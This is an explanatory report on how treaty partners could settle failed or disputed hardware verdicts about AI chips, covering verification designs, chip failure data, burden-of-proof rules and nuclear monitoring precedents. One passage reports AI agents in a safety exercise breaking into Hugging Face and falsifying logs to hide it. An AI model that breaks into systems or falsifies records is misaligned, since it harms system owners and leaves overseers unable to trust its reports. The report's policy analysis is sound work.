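# Adjudicating a failed or disputed hardware compliance verdict under an AI treaty

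## What a hardware compliance verdict is and how it can fail

A hardware compliance verdict is a short statement, produced by hardware in a data centre, that a computation either complied with a rule of an artificial intelligence (AI) treaty or did not. Proposed international treaties on AI would limit what states may do with the technology, such as how large a model they train or which models they put to use. Rival states are unlikely to take each other's word on such limits. AI systems run on specialised chips, housed in large numbers in data centres, and several designs would have hardware there report whether the computation stays within the agreed rules.

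The verdict is a single word so that it doesn't reveal the parties' secrets. Companies want to protect their models, training data and customers' requests, and armed forces have even more to protect. But a single word doesn't explain the result. "Noncompliant" could mean that the inspected state cheated, that its device was faulty, or that an enemy tampered with its equipment. The treaty partners then need a procedure to establish what happened.

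The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from cryptography. The prover is the party whose hardware is being checked, meaning a state and the companies under it. The verifier is the party that relies on the verdict, which may be a rival state or a treaty body. In a reciprocal treaty, each state would be the prover for its own hardware and the verifier for other states' hardware. In this report, a flag is any event that needs an explanation, whether it is a noncompliant verdict, a failed check or a device not reporting when it should.

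### Where diplomacy stands

No such treaty is in force, and one would achieve little without the United States and China, which have so far agreed only to talk. In late September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ little except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

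The second round of US-China AI talks was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group. The agenda was expected to cover basic questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account tied to China's state broadcaster, lists those still open: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents domestically. News coverage so far describes the preparations for the round but not its results.

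Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The incident channel depends on each side's willingness to report incidents to the other. Nothing announced so far gives either state a right to check the other's computers, so everything that follows about verdicts and disputes concerns proposed designs.

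### Two places for the monitor

In one family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a small security processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. It monitors the chip's work, checks it against the treaty's rules, and can block or report a computation that breaks them. It reports through attestation, in which a device sends a signed message to prove its identity and the state of its software to a remote verifier. Usually, the verifier first sends the device a fresh random number. The device combines that number with a fingerprint of the software it is running, signs the result with a secret key it holds, and sends it back. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old message, and the signature ties the answer to one particular device.

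All of this depends on the chip being what its maker claims. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, Cankaya doubts that two hostile states could ever both be confident of that. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the distribution of the impurities that make silicon conduct, which adds no circuitry and is very hard to detect with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

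The working paper therefore places the monitor on the cable instead of in the chip. Its central tool is the commitment, which relies on a hash function to turn a record of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record produces a very different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash. A party that hands over the hash commits to the record's contents without revealing them, and anyone who sees the record later can check it against the hash.

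In Cankaya's design, simple devices called network taps sit on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They hash all the traffic, both requests and answers, without interpreting it. The hashes leave the building over an optical fibre, and a passive splitter divides the signal so that the prover and verifier receive and store the same stream. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent out nothing else. It also keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of hashes represents.

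The verifier later picks a sample of the stored hashes and challenges the prover to produce the records behind them. The records never leave the prover's site, but go into an evaluation environment, an isolated facility where a computer the prover trusts and a computer the verifier trusts examine the same data. Each computer reassembles the records, compares them with the hashes and the manifest, reruns the claimed computation and screens it against the treaty's rules. If the two computers agree, the environment releases a result in a format fixed beforehand. For a clean sample, the result could be just the list of challenged hashes, while a noncompliant verdict could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

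Checking a small random sample of workloads can be enough, because a violator must escape detection every time to stay hidden. Suppose the verifier checks one workload in a thousand, at random, and a covert project consists of 5,000 forbidden workloads. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. This calculation covers only workloads that cross a tapped link. At a monitored site, guards, cameras and cabling inspections are meant to keep the prover from tampering with the taps or routing work around them. These measures do not reveal data centres that the verifier does not know about, and finding those is a separate problem that Cankaya's design does not address.

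Operators could add Cankaya's system to existing data centres using parts already on the market. The target cost is below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. The design is a draft, published to attract corrections, and no one has yet tested the complete system against an attack in a laboratory.

### What a flag shows by itself

Three conditions end Cankaya's check before it can produce a verdict. In the simplest, the prover cannot supply the challenged record, or supplies one that does not match its commitment. Cankaya treats this as an outright failure of the challenge. That is reasonable, because the prover received every hash when the verifier did and could have recomputed it, so it should have objected at the time if the tap had hashed wrongly. Still, this is a failure to keep records, and it does not show what the records contained. A state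 that ran a forbidden job has a motive to lose the evidence, but stored data also decays, and one flipped bit is enough to prevent a match.

A verdict can also fail when the record is intact but the repeated computation does not reproduce the output that the prover committed to. Either the prover declared false metadata (the settings needed to repeat the run), or something in the setup malfunctioned, or the workload was not what the prover claimed. Results can differ even when the prover is honest, because computers round after each arithmetic step. Adding the same numbers in a different order may therefore give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. Verde, an earlier system that Cankaya cites, controls the order of operations and obtains results identical to the last bit on several models of Nvidia processor. Where operators control the order in this way, a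 mismatch is much harder to attribute to rounding.

The two sides' computers may also disagree. In that case nothing leaves the evaluation environment, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. The verifier and the prover are equally suspect, because either computer may be defective or rigged. A rigged computer on the verifier's side could even use blocked results to leak data. It would deliberately give a wrong answer whenever a certain secret bit in the prover's data was a one, and the verifier would learn that bit from the missing result. Enough of these "faults" could leak something valuable. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a fault budget, a rate of unexplained failures beyond which suspicion arises. The paper does not fully explain how this fits with an investigation after every disagreement. The sensible reading is that each disagreement gets a technical look and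 a formal inquiry begins once the budget runs out.

A noncompliant verdict carries more weight than any of these. In the network-tap design, it can appear only if the prover's own computer has reached the same conclusion, so the prover can hardly claim that a hostile machine invented it. In a flexHEG design, a single device issues the verdict, so a prover that distrusts the device will also reject the verdict. Even when the computers agree, the verdict establishes only that the recorded workload met the screening software's definition of a breach. The software can misjudge a borderline case, particularly where the rule depends on what a user intended, and the traffic may not show who ordered the workload.

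Silence is the least informative signal. Under flexHEG, it means that a chip's expected attestations stop arriving; with network taps, the stream of hashes stops or an audit result fails to appear. The cause could be a cut cable or a state that has switched off the monitor to work unobserved. Cankaya reasons that a cheating prover gains little by only disabling the verifier's devices, because their absence is conspicuous, and would also have to make them produce plausible forgeries. Prolonged silence is therefore a poor way to cheat in secret, though it may suit a state that no longer cares about secrecy.

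### Five candidate explanations

Any of these flags may result from a deliberate violation by the state, whose leadership has decided to train or run something that the treaty forbids. Verification exists to detect such violations, and Cankaya designs for the hardest case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude.

That assumption is prudent for detection, but a treaty body would also want to distinguish breaches involving the state from those it had no part in. A company may break the rules for profit without its government's knowledge, or an employee may divert chips to a private project. The flag would look the same in all these cases, but the government's conduct afterwards would probably differ. A state that had no part in the breach can open the site, prosecute those responsible and shut the project down without serious harm to its own interests.

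Faults are the innocent explanation for a failed verdict. They include failing chips, corrupted storage, bad cables and errors in the evaluation software. In a common-mode fault, one defect, such as a faulty update, makes many devices fail together, which resembles a coordinated act.

A frame-up is tampering meant to make a compliant state look as if it broke the treaty. The culprit might be the verifier, a domestic opponent of the treaty, or a third state that wants it to collapse. Cankaya's malicious verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets, and defences against theft do not necessarily stop someone from planting evidence.

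The last candidate is that AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, may start computations without any human instruction. VOA, citing Reuters, describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If agents falsified a prover's logs, the prover might hand over records and a manifest in good faith and still be wrong about what ran on its own machines. The agents could not alter hashes that had already left the building, so the false account could show up as a mismatch that looks exactly like a lie by the state.

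### A flagged site and the attribution problem

To compare these possibilities, suppose a state declares a national fleet of 1,000,000 AI chips, and a flag concerns one site with 10,000 of them, 1 per cent of the fleet. Each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of the rated 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022. The site then performs 4×10^18 operations per second, or about 3.5×10^23 a day, and the whole fleet performs 100 times as many. These figures are assumptions and do not describe any actual country.

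When the site's flag arrives, it carries no label that identifies its cause. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and shows that both of the simple responses to it fail. The argument starts from a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell of the covert adversary, an opponent who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. Such an opponent refrains when

p × C > G,

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating. But detection in this formula means more than a flag. If the treaty partners excuse most anomalies as malfunctions, a cheater pays only in the fraction a of cases in which they trace the flag to its true cause, and the condition becomes p × a × C > G. Take a violation that raises a flag nine times in ten and would cost the violator ten times what it hopes to gain. With perfect attribution the expected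 penalty is nine times the gain, and cheating is foolish. If only one flag in ten leads to a correct finding, the expected penalty falls to 0.9 times the gain, and cheating pays. The sensors are equally good in both cases.

Treating every anomaly as a breach is no better. If each chip in the example fleet produced one unexplained flag every ten years, a rate chosen only for illustration, the state would face 100,000 flags a year, or about 274 a day. An agreement would be unlikely to survive that many accusations, and its members would soon stop believing the true ones. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

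Cankaya's solution requires engineers to test the system before deployment to learn what its typical false positives look like and where they originate. It also requires the prover and verifier to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation, a procedure that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". Those two outcomes are too few for the five explanations above, because a rogue employee's malice is not the state's, and an agent that nobody instructed fits neither category well. Cankaya does not supply the procedure, calling the meaning of "investigation" a partly political question that is out of scope, but asks readers what the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons could teach about designing one.

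## How often honest hardware fails, and what the failures look like

A fleet of a million AI chips would normally have several hundred failures a day. Most of the evidence comes from companies that train large models. Thousands of chips work so closely together during training that one failure can stop the whole job, so engineers record each interruption and look for its cause. Most of the chips in these records are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type that includes Nvidia's H100.

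### Failures per chip-day

Meta published the best-known count in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on training a language model with 405 billion parameters. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the training job had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor caused another 72. The report gives the share caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 per cent. The counts for all causes add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong.

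A chip-day is one chip running for one day. This job ran 16,384 chips for 54 days, or about 885,000 chip-days, and had 220 GPU and memory failures, or about one per 4,000 chip-days. At that rate, the example fleet of 1,000,000 chips would have about 250 such failures a day, and the flagged site, with 10,000 chips, would have 2.5. Failures from all causes, including software bugs and network cables, would come to about 470 a day for the fleet and 4.7 for the site.

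*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) provides newer data from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs to a server, the usual arrangement for H100s, that is one interruption per 3,500 chip-days. Meta's engineers had fixed particular defects and aggressively removed malfunctioning chips, which cut faulty GPU computation to 7.4 per cent of interruptions. Memory had become the largest cause, at 22.9 per cent. These two causes would produce about 87 failures a day in the example fleet, a third of the Llama 3 estimate.

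That lower figure may be too optimistic. Salpekar and colleagues also report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day (one per 1,250 chip-days). The two rates are consistent only if chips in larger clusters fail more often or if the servers held fewer chips than assumed here. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an intermediate estimate of roughly one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

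| Source and type of failure | Chip-days per failure | Fleet, per day | Site, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, GPU and memory | 4,000 | 250 | 2.5 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, all causes | 2,100 | 470 | 4.7 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, GPU and memory, 32,000-GPU job | 11,500 | 87 | 0.9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, all causes, 32,000-GPU job | 3,500 | 290 | 2.9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, all causes, 100,000 GPUs | 1,250 | 800 | 8 |

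These are averages, and actual rates vary considerably. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a finding that the failure rate in one cluster of 16,000 older Nvidia chips varied sevenfold over time.

Not every failure becomes a flag, either. If each chip has a monitor beside it, the verifier notices when a chip drops out because its attestations stop, but with network taps, a crashed job may leave only a short but truthful record. The table is best read as showing how often innocent events that can lead to flags occur.

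### Silent data corruption

A crash is easy to notice. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error, and the job continues. Silent corruption matters more for a treaty than crashes do, because someone who repeats the computation will get a different result, which makes the original record look false.

The usual cause is a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's fleet that about 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. The rate on 11 computing platforms ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. These are lower bounds, because testing is never exhaustive. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices in its account of how it keeps AI hardware reliable. Testing hardware on arrival would not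 solve the problem. On one Google platform, tests before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the machines eventually found to be defective, partly because some chips work at first and degrade in use.

Google also found that AI accelerators already known to be defective had a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one per chip every 45 days. If one chip in a thousand is defective, the example fleet contains 1,000 defective chips, which together would produce about 22 wrong outputs a day. The site contains ten, which would produce one every four or five days. Operators would remove some of these chips, lowering the totals, but a few very bad chips could raise them well above these median-based estimates.

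The verifier would see few of these errors because it examines only a sample. If it checks one workload in a thousand, and each wrong output spoils one workload, the fleet's 22 errors a day would cause one failed replay about every 45 days. Most innocent flags would then come from crashes, lost records and broken monitors. Silent corruption can also occur in the evaluation environment's computers, which could make their results differ even when the record is sound.

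Companies find only the corruption that does visible damage. Meta attributed six interruptions in the Llama 3 run to such corruption, a rate equivalent to about seven a day in the example fleet. In the later job, Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from corrupted data and related numerical errors, and Meta's engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the parameters' position to identify the server that held them.

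### Why an honest replay can differ

Even when every chip works perfectly, rounding can also make a repeated computation differ from the original if the numbers are added in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice. Each time, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

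The order can change with how busy the server is. To use a chip fully, operators process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may divide up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. A replay that runs one request alone may therefore produce slightly different numbers from the original. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

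For an exact replay, the prover must therefore record the composition of the batch, the random numbers and the software version as well as the model and the request, and the software must perform each sum in a fixed order. Meta built a training procedure that meets these requirements to find faulty servers. As Salpekar and colleagues explain, engineers feed in the same data each time, switch off certain speed optimisations and stop the software from choosing its calculation method afresh on every run. Any server whose saved results differ from the others' is suspect. Google kept machines for a similar purpose while training its Gemini models and replayed steps when it suspected corruption, according to the reference notes *silent data corruption*.

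The method can work even when results must match bit for bit. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's corruption tests with 15 that had passed. With a compiler that fixes the order of instructions, all 15 healthy servers produced identical results. However, the experiment covered only one company's servers running one kind of job, and a treaty would have to cover many kinds of servers and jobs.

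Network taps hash traffic in packets as it passes, and Cankaya notes that ordinary operating systems may divide the same data into packets differently on each run. A prover that plans to regenerate its traffic instead of storing it would therefore need special networking software to reproduce the original hashes.

### Faults in the attestation system

The company studies count chip and job failures, not attestation failures. The nearest precedents for attestation failures come from other systems that rely on certificates and approved software.

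A verifier relies on a digital certificate to confirm that a device's signing key is genuine, and certificates expire. If nobody renews a certificate in time, healthy devices that depend on it all fail the check at once. On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software disrupted mobile service on two separate networks that used it, O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan.

Updates to firmware, the basic software built into a device, can cause a similar failure. Attestation compares a fingerprint of the installed software with the fingerprint of an approved version. An update changes the fingerprint, so if a data centre installs the update before the verifier adds the new fingerprint to its list, every updated device will fail. BitLocker, which encrypts the disk on Windows computers, can cause the same problem because it normally unlocks the disk only if the startup software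 matches earlier measurements. A firmware update can lock out the rightful owner until they enter a recovery key, so Microsoft advises suspending BitLocker first.

The verifier's servers, or the connection to them, may also go down. The record of Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, gives some idea of how often shared services fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counts eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. GPU errors caused none. An attestation service that depended on the same network or power supply would have stopped responding along with the chips.

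### Telling a fault from a violation

Investigators could start with where the flags occur. Independent faults should be spread across the fleet roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so a site with 1 per cent of the chips should have about 1 per cent of the failures. If the site averages 2.9 failures a day, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 1,200 days. But that assumes a constant rate. If the rate tripled for a while, which is well within the sevenfold variation already mentioned, the site would have ten or more failures on more than one day in three during that period.

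The pattern of failures within a site is also informative. A defective part tends to fail repeatedly, as Meta's seven servers did, whereas a forbidden training run would normally involve many chips working together. But one broken chip can halt thousands of healthy ones in the same job, so investigators would have to find where the trouble started before concluding anything from the number of devices affected. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, Meta's diagnostic software identified the responsible server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Meta's own engineers staged those failures to simulate accidents, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform against an operator trying to mislead it.

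If a suspect chip repeats its error when retested under observation, a fault becomes much more likely, but investigators learn little if it does not. When Google returned selected defective chips to their manufacturers, the manufacturers could not reproduce the bad behaviour in 36 per cent of cases, according to Mitra and colleagues. Some of those chips may have been sound, since Google sometimes returned a whole group when it could not identify the defective one. The manufacturers also often could not run Google's full workloads, partly for legal reasons, and investigators would face a similar difficulty in a dispute over secret models. Another 7 per cent of the chips were damaged in transit.

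A retest on site may not reproduce the failure either. Three of the 15 faulty servers that Ma and colleagues examined made no errors in the first experiment, although all three showed at least a trace of corruption in the second. Others made errors in short bursts, separated by long stretches without any. Meta explains that corruption can depend on the data, voltage, temperature and age of the device, so a retest under slightly different conditions may miss it. A state caught with a false record could therefore blame a defect that will not reappear, and a retest alone could not disprove the claim.

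Error logs would help with ordinary breakdowns. Nvidia's chips issue numbered error codes, and a code recorded at the time of a claimed hardware failure supports the claim. Silent corruption by definition leaves no code. The same symptom can also have different causes. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced 62 illegal memory accesses in large training jobs, 21 to faulty infrastructure and 41 to users' own code. Infrastructure also caused 21 of the 26 cases in which a job hung. One silent fault took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate. These engineers had full access to the machines and every reason to be truthful, while a treaty body might have neither advantage. A prover controls its own logs and can edit them unless it has already committed to their contents.

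The pattern of errors in a wrong result could provide physical evidence that does not depend on logs. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. About half of the corrupted values had turned to zero. Errors also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because the chip processes data in groups that share circuits. Errors that follow this pattern would point towards a broken circuit, while a record in which every number is different would not. But the simulation covered one class of defect in a cut-down model of a chip, and anyone fabricating an excuse could imitate the published patterns.

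Flags that appear only when a particular project runs can come from honest hardware. This pattern is probably the most tempting sign of a violation, since a random fault has no connection with whether a job is legal, but it can mislead badly because demanding work can bring out real defects. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that intensive training can activate weaknesses that a factory stress test would probably miss. On two of the servers that Ma and colleagues tested, errors peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a job puts extra load on the system. New projects also bring new code with new bugs. A large, legal training run could therefore produce a cluster of flags from its first day.

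### When many devices fail together

Common-mode faults make most of these signs unreliable. The flags arrive together, concentrate wherever the defective component is in use, and may recur on every retest. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that put solid-state drives into read-only mode, so they could no longer save data. If the same bug hit the drives where a prover keeps its treaty records, the prover might be unable to answer challenges about many workloads, and the loss would look like deliberate destruction of evidence.

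Security software can cause many machines to fail at once. On 19 July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Treaty monitors would probably all run the same software, because both sides would have to inspect and approve it. One bad update could therefore disable all of them.

Investigators can recognize such a fault by which devices fail. A bad update should affect devices with that version but not others in the same building, regardless of what they were computing. If other treaty members use the same monitor, their devices should fail as well, and the verifier may find the fault in its own fleet. Investigators therefore need an accurate inventory of versions and suppliers from before the event. Even a perfect match between the failures and a software version would not prove that the defect was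 an accident, because a saboteur could have distributed the bad update.

### The Vela flash

Arms control has already had one unexplained alarm from a sensor with an excellent record. On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light over the far south of the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes briefly, dims as the shock wave hides the fireball, then brightens again for longer. Vela satellites had detected dozens of atmospheric tests by this pattern. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, but neither has admitted to a test.

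President Carter's administration convened a scientific panel under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1980, the panel concluded that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The satellite's two light sensors had given readings of the flash's relative brightness that differed in a way not seen in earlier tests. The difference suggested a source close to the satellite, such as sunlight reflecting off debris from a tiny meteoroid's impact. Aircraft sent to collect radioactive fallout found none.

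Other government scientists disagreed at the time. The Naval Research Laboratory judged that underwater sound recordings pointed to a nuclear test. In 2018, the researchers Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued again for a nuclear test, adding reports of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep soon after the flash. Nobody could repeat the event, and the ageing satellite's detector for the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion was not working that day. Experts still disagree about whether the sensors detected a nuclear explosion.

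## When a chip stops reporting

Investigators can recompute a disputed record, but they have nothing to recompute when a chip stops reporting. The cause may be anything from a cut cable to a forbidden job. The example fleet could have about 250 GPU and memory failures a day, too many for the treaty partners to debate each case from scratch. They need a standing rule about what to assume until the cause is known.

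### Who has to prove what

The most lenient rule treats silence as a fault until the verifier shows otherwise, even though the prover holds the chip, the building and the logs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a government could exploit this by claiming that some chips are missing and moving them to a secret data centre. That claim is plausible only if honest owners also lose chips at a noticeable rate, so better tracking of all chips would weaken it.

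The strictest rule treats silence as noncompliance until the prover shows otherwise. Nuclear non-proliferation offers some precedent, since refusing to cooperate there can count as a sign of a violation, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But a chip can also stop reporting because it broke down, without anyone refusing to cooperate. Under this rule, a compliant state might face 250 new accusations a day, and for each it would have to prove that a dead chip had computed nothing forbidden since its last report. The rule would also let anyone able to cut a cable put the state in breach.

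Baker and colleagues also mention the milder option of defining a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation. The state would then be held responsible for its undisputed failure to report, and its accusers would not have to claim that it had trained a forbidden model.

A grace period is the obvious compromise. For the first seven days, say, the treaty partners assume a fault, since that is the most likely explanation, and the burden of proof stays with the verifier. After that, the prover has had time for repairs and must account for the chip. A cheater can abuse this rule by bringing each chip back just before its deadline and letting another stop reporting, so that no chip is ever overdue. A hostile verifier could also abuse it by holding up spare parts at the border until the deadline passes.

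The International Court of Justice has ruled on a dispute in which one side controlled access to the evidence. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the Court but could not prove who had laid the mines. In its 1949 judgment, the Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, nor did it shift the burden of proof. But because that control could prevent Britain from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court inferred that Albania had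 known about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

By this reasoning, silence at a site under one state's exclusive control would not prove a violation, but the verifier could build a case from indirect evidence. Such evidence would include electricity use that stays high after the chips have supposedly failed, or silences that repeatedly end just before the deadline. But in the same case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to hold the refusal against it. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data centre would probably cite that part of the judgment.

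### Nuclear monitors that went quiet

Treaty monitoring stations that stopped transmitting have already caused one international dispute. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a missile test at Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Russia hosts several stations that sample the air for radioactive particles as part of a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. According to The Fiji Times, Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". VOA News reported in *Radiation Monitoring Stations Offline After Mysterious Russian Blast* (2019) that two more stopped transmitting on 13 August. Later accounts put the total at five.

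The host state operates these stations. In Russia the operator was the Defence Ministry, which had also conducted the missile test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's head, published a simulation that showed the plume reaching Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August, about when the stations there stopped reporting. Michael Schöppner, a risk scientist in Vienna, said in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that someone might have switched the stations off because they lay in the path of air from the region.

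*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. The calculation does not rule out Russia's explanation of a network problem, because a single network fault could silence several stations together. The timing of the plume is stronger but not conclusive evidence of intent. The test-ban treaty is not in force, so the CTBTO could not demand an inspection.

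If Russia did mean to hide the accident, it gained little. *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that four international stations had already detected an event that coincided with the explosion. Russia's weather service later listed isotopes that confirmed nuclear fission, although Pollack suggests that the missing data might have revealed more about the engine's design. RFE/RL reported that by 20 August two of the silent stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were working again and sending the missing data. If a chip's monitor lost its connection but kept signing and storing records, it could also send them later, and the silence would only have delayed the reports.

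When Iran had monitoring cameras removed in 2022, it left a gap that was much harder to repair. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed more monitoring equipment than Iran's basic safeguards agreement required. Iran stopped honouring these extra commitments in February 2021 but let the cameras run, with the recordings kept under seal in Iran. The IAEA hoped this would preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of equipment and material that lets inspectors trust a later inventory. In June 2022, Iran had 27 cameras removed but left in place about 40 that were covered by its safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

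After the removal, the IAEA reported that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras returned within three to four weeks and the old recordings stayed under seal (reproduced by Iran Watch as *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras*, 2022). After a longer gap, it would need much stricter safeguards. That September, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that even if Iran resumed compliance, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming its declared centrifuges and heavy water (quoted in The Jewish Press, 2022). The IAEA had in effect based its grace period on how long a gap the surviving evidence could cover. Chips may allow less time, because a model trained during a gap is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere before the chips resume reporting, whereas inspectors might still find an undeclared centrifuge.

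An earlier gap in Iran had a less clear cause. In June 2021, an apparent attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. Iran then removed all four, and the destroyed camera's footage went missing, according to Sawt Beirut International. Iran allowed replacements in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime. An outsider may have caused the gap, but Iran prolonged it. An AI treaty could excuse a state for the sabotage of a monitor but still set a deadline for letting the verifier replace it.

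### Chips that need a licence to run

The hardware design can determine whether a chip keeps working after it stops reporting. A fail-closed chip stops working when it goes too long without renewed permission, while a fail-open chip keeps working and the verifier learns only that it has stopped reporting.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a fail-closed design with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every AI chip. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of treaty states. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an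 "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

A network outage could also stop chips whose owners are complying, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes delivery on a physical drive. A licence that lasts for days builds a grace period into the chip. A cheater can use the chip until the licence runs out, but cannot extend it by inventing an excuse.

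Other proposals also limit how much work a chip can do. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each chip receives a finite budget of operations and must check in to renew it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let a chip with an expired licence run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. A budget of operations limits hidden work directly, because a chip that stops reporting can perform only the operations it has left, however long it goes without checking in.

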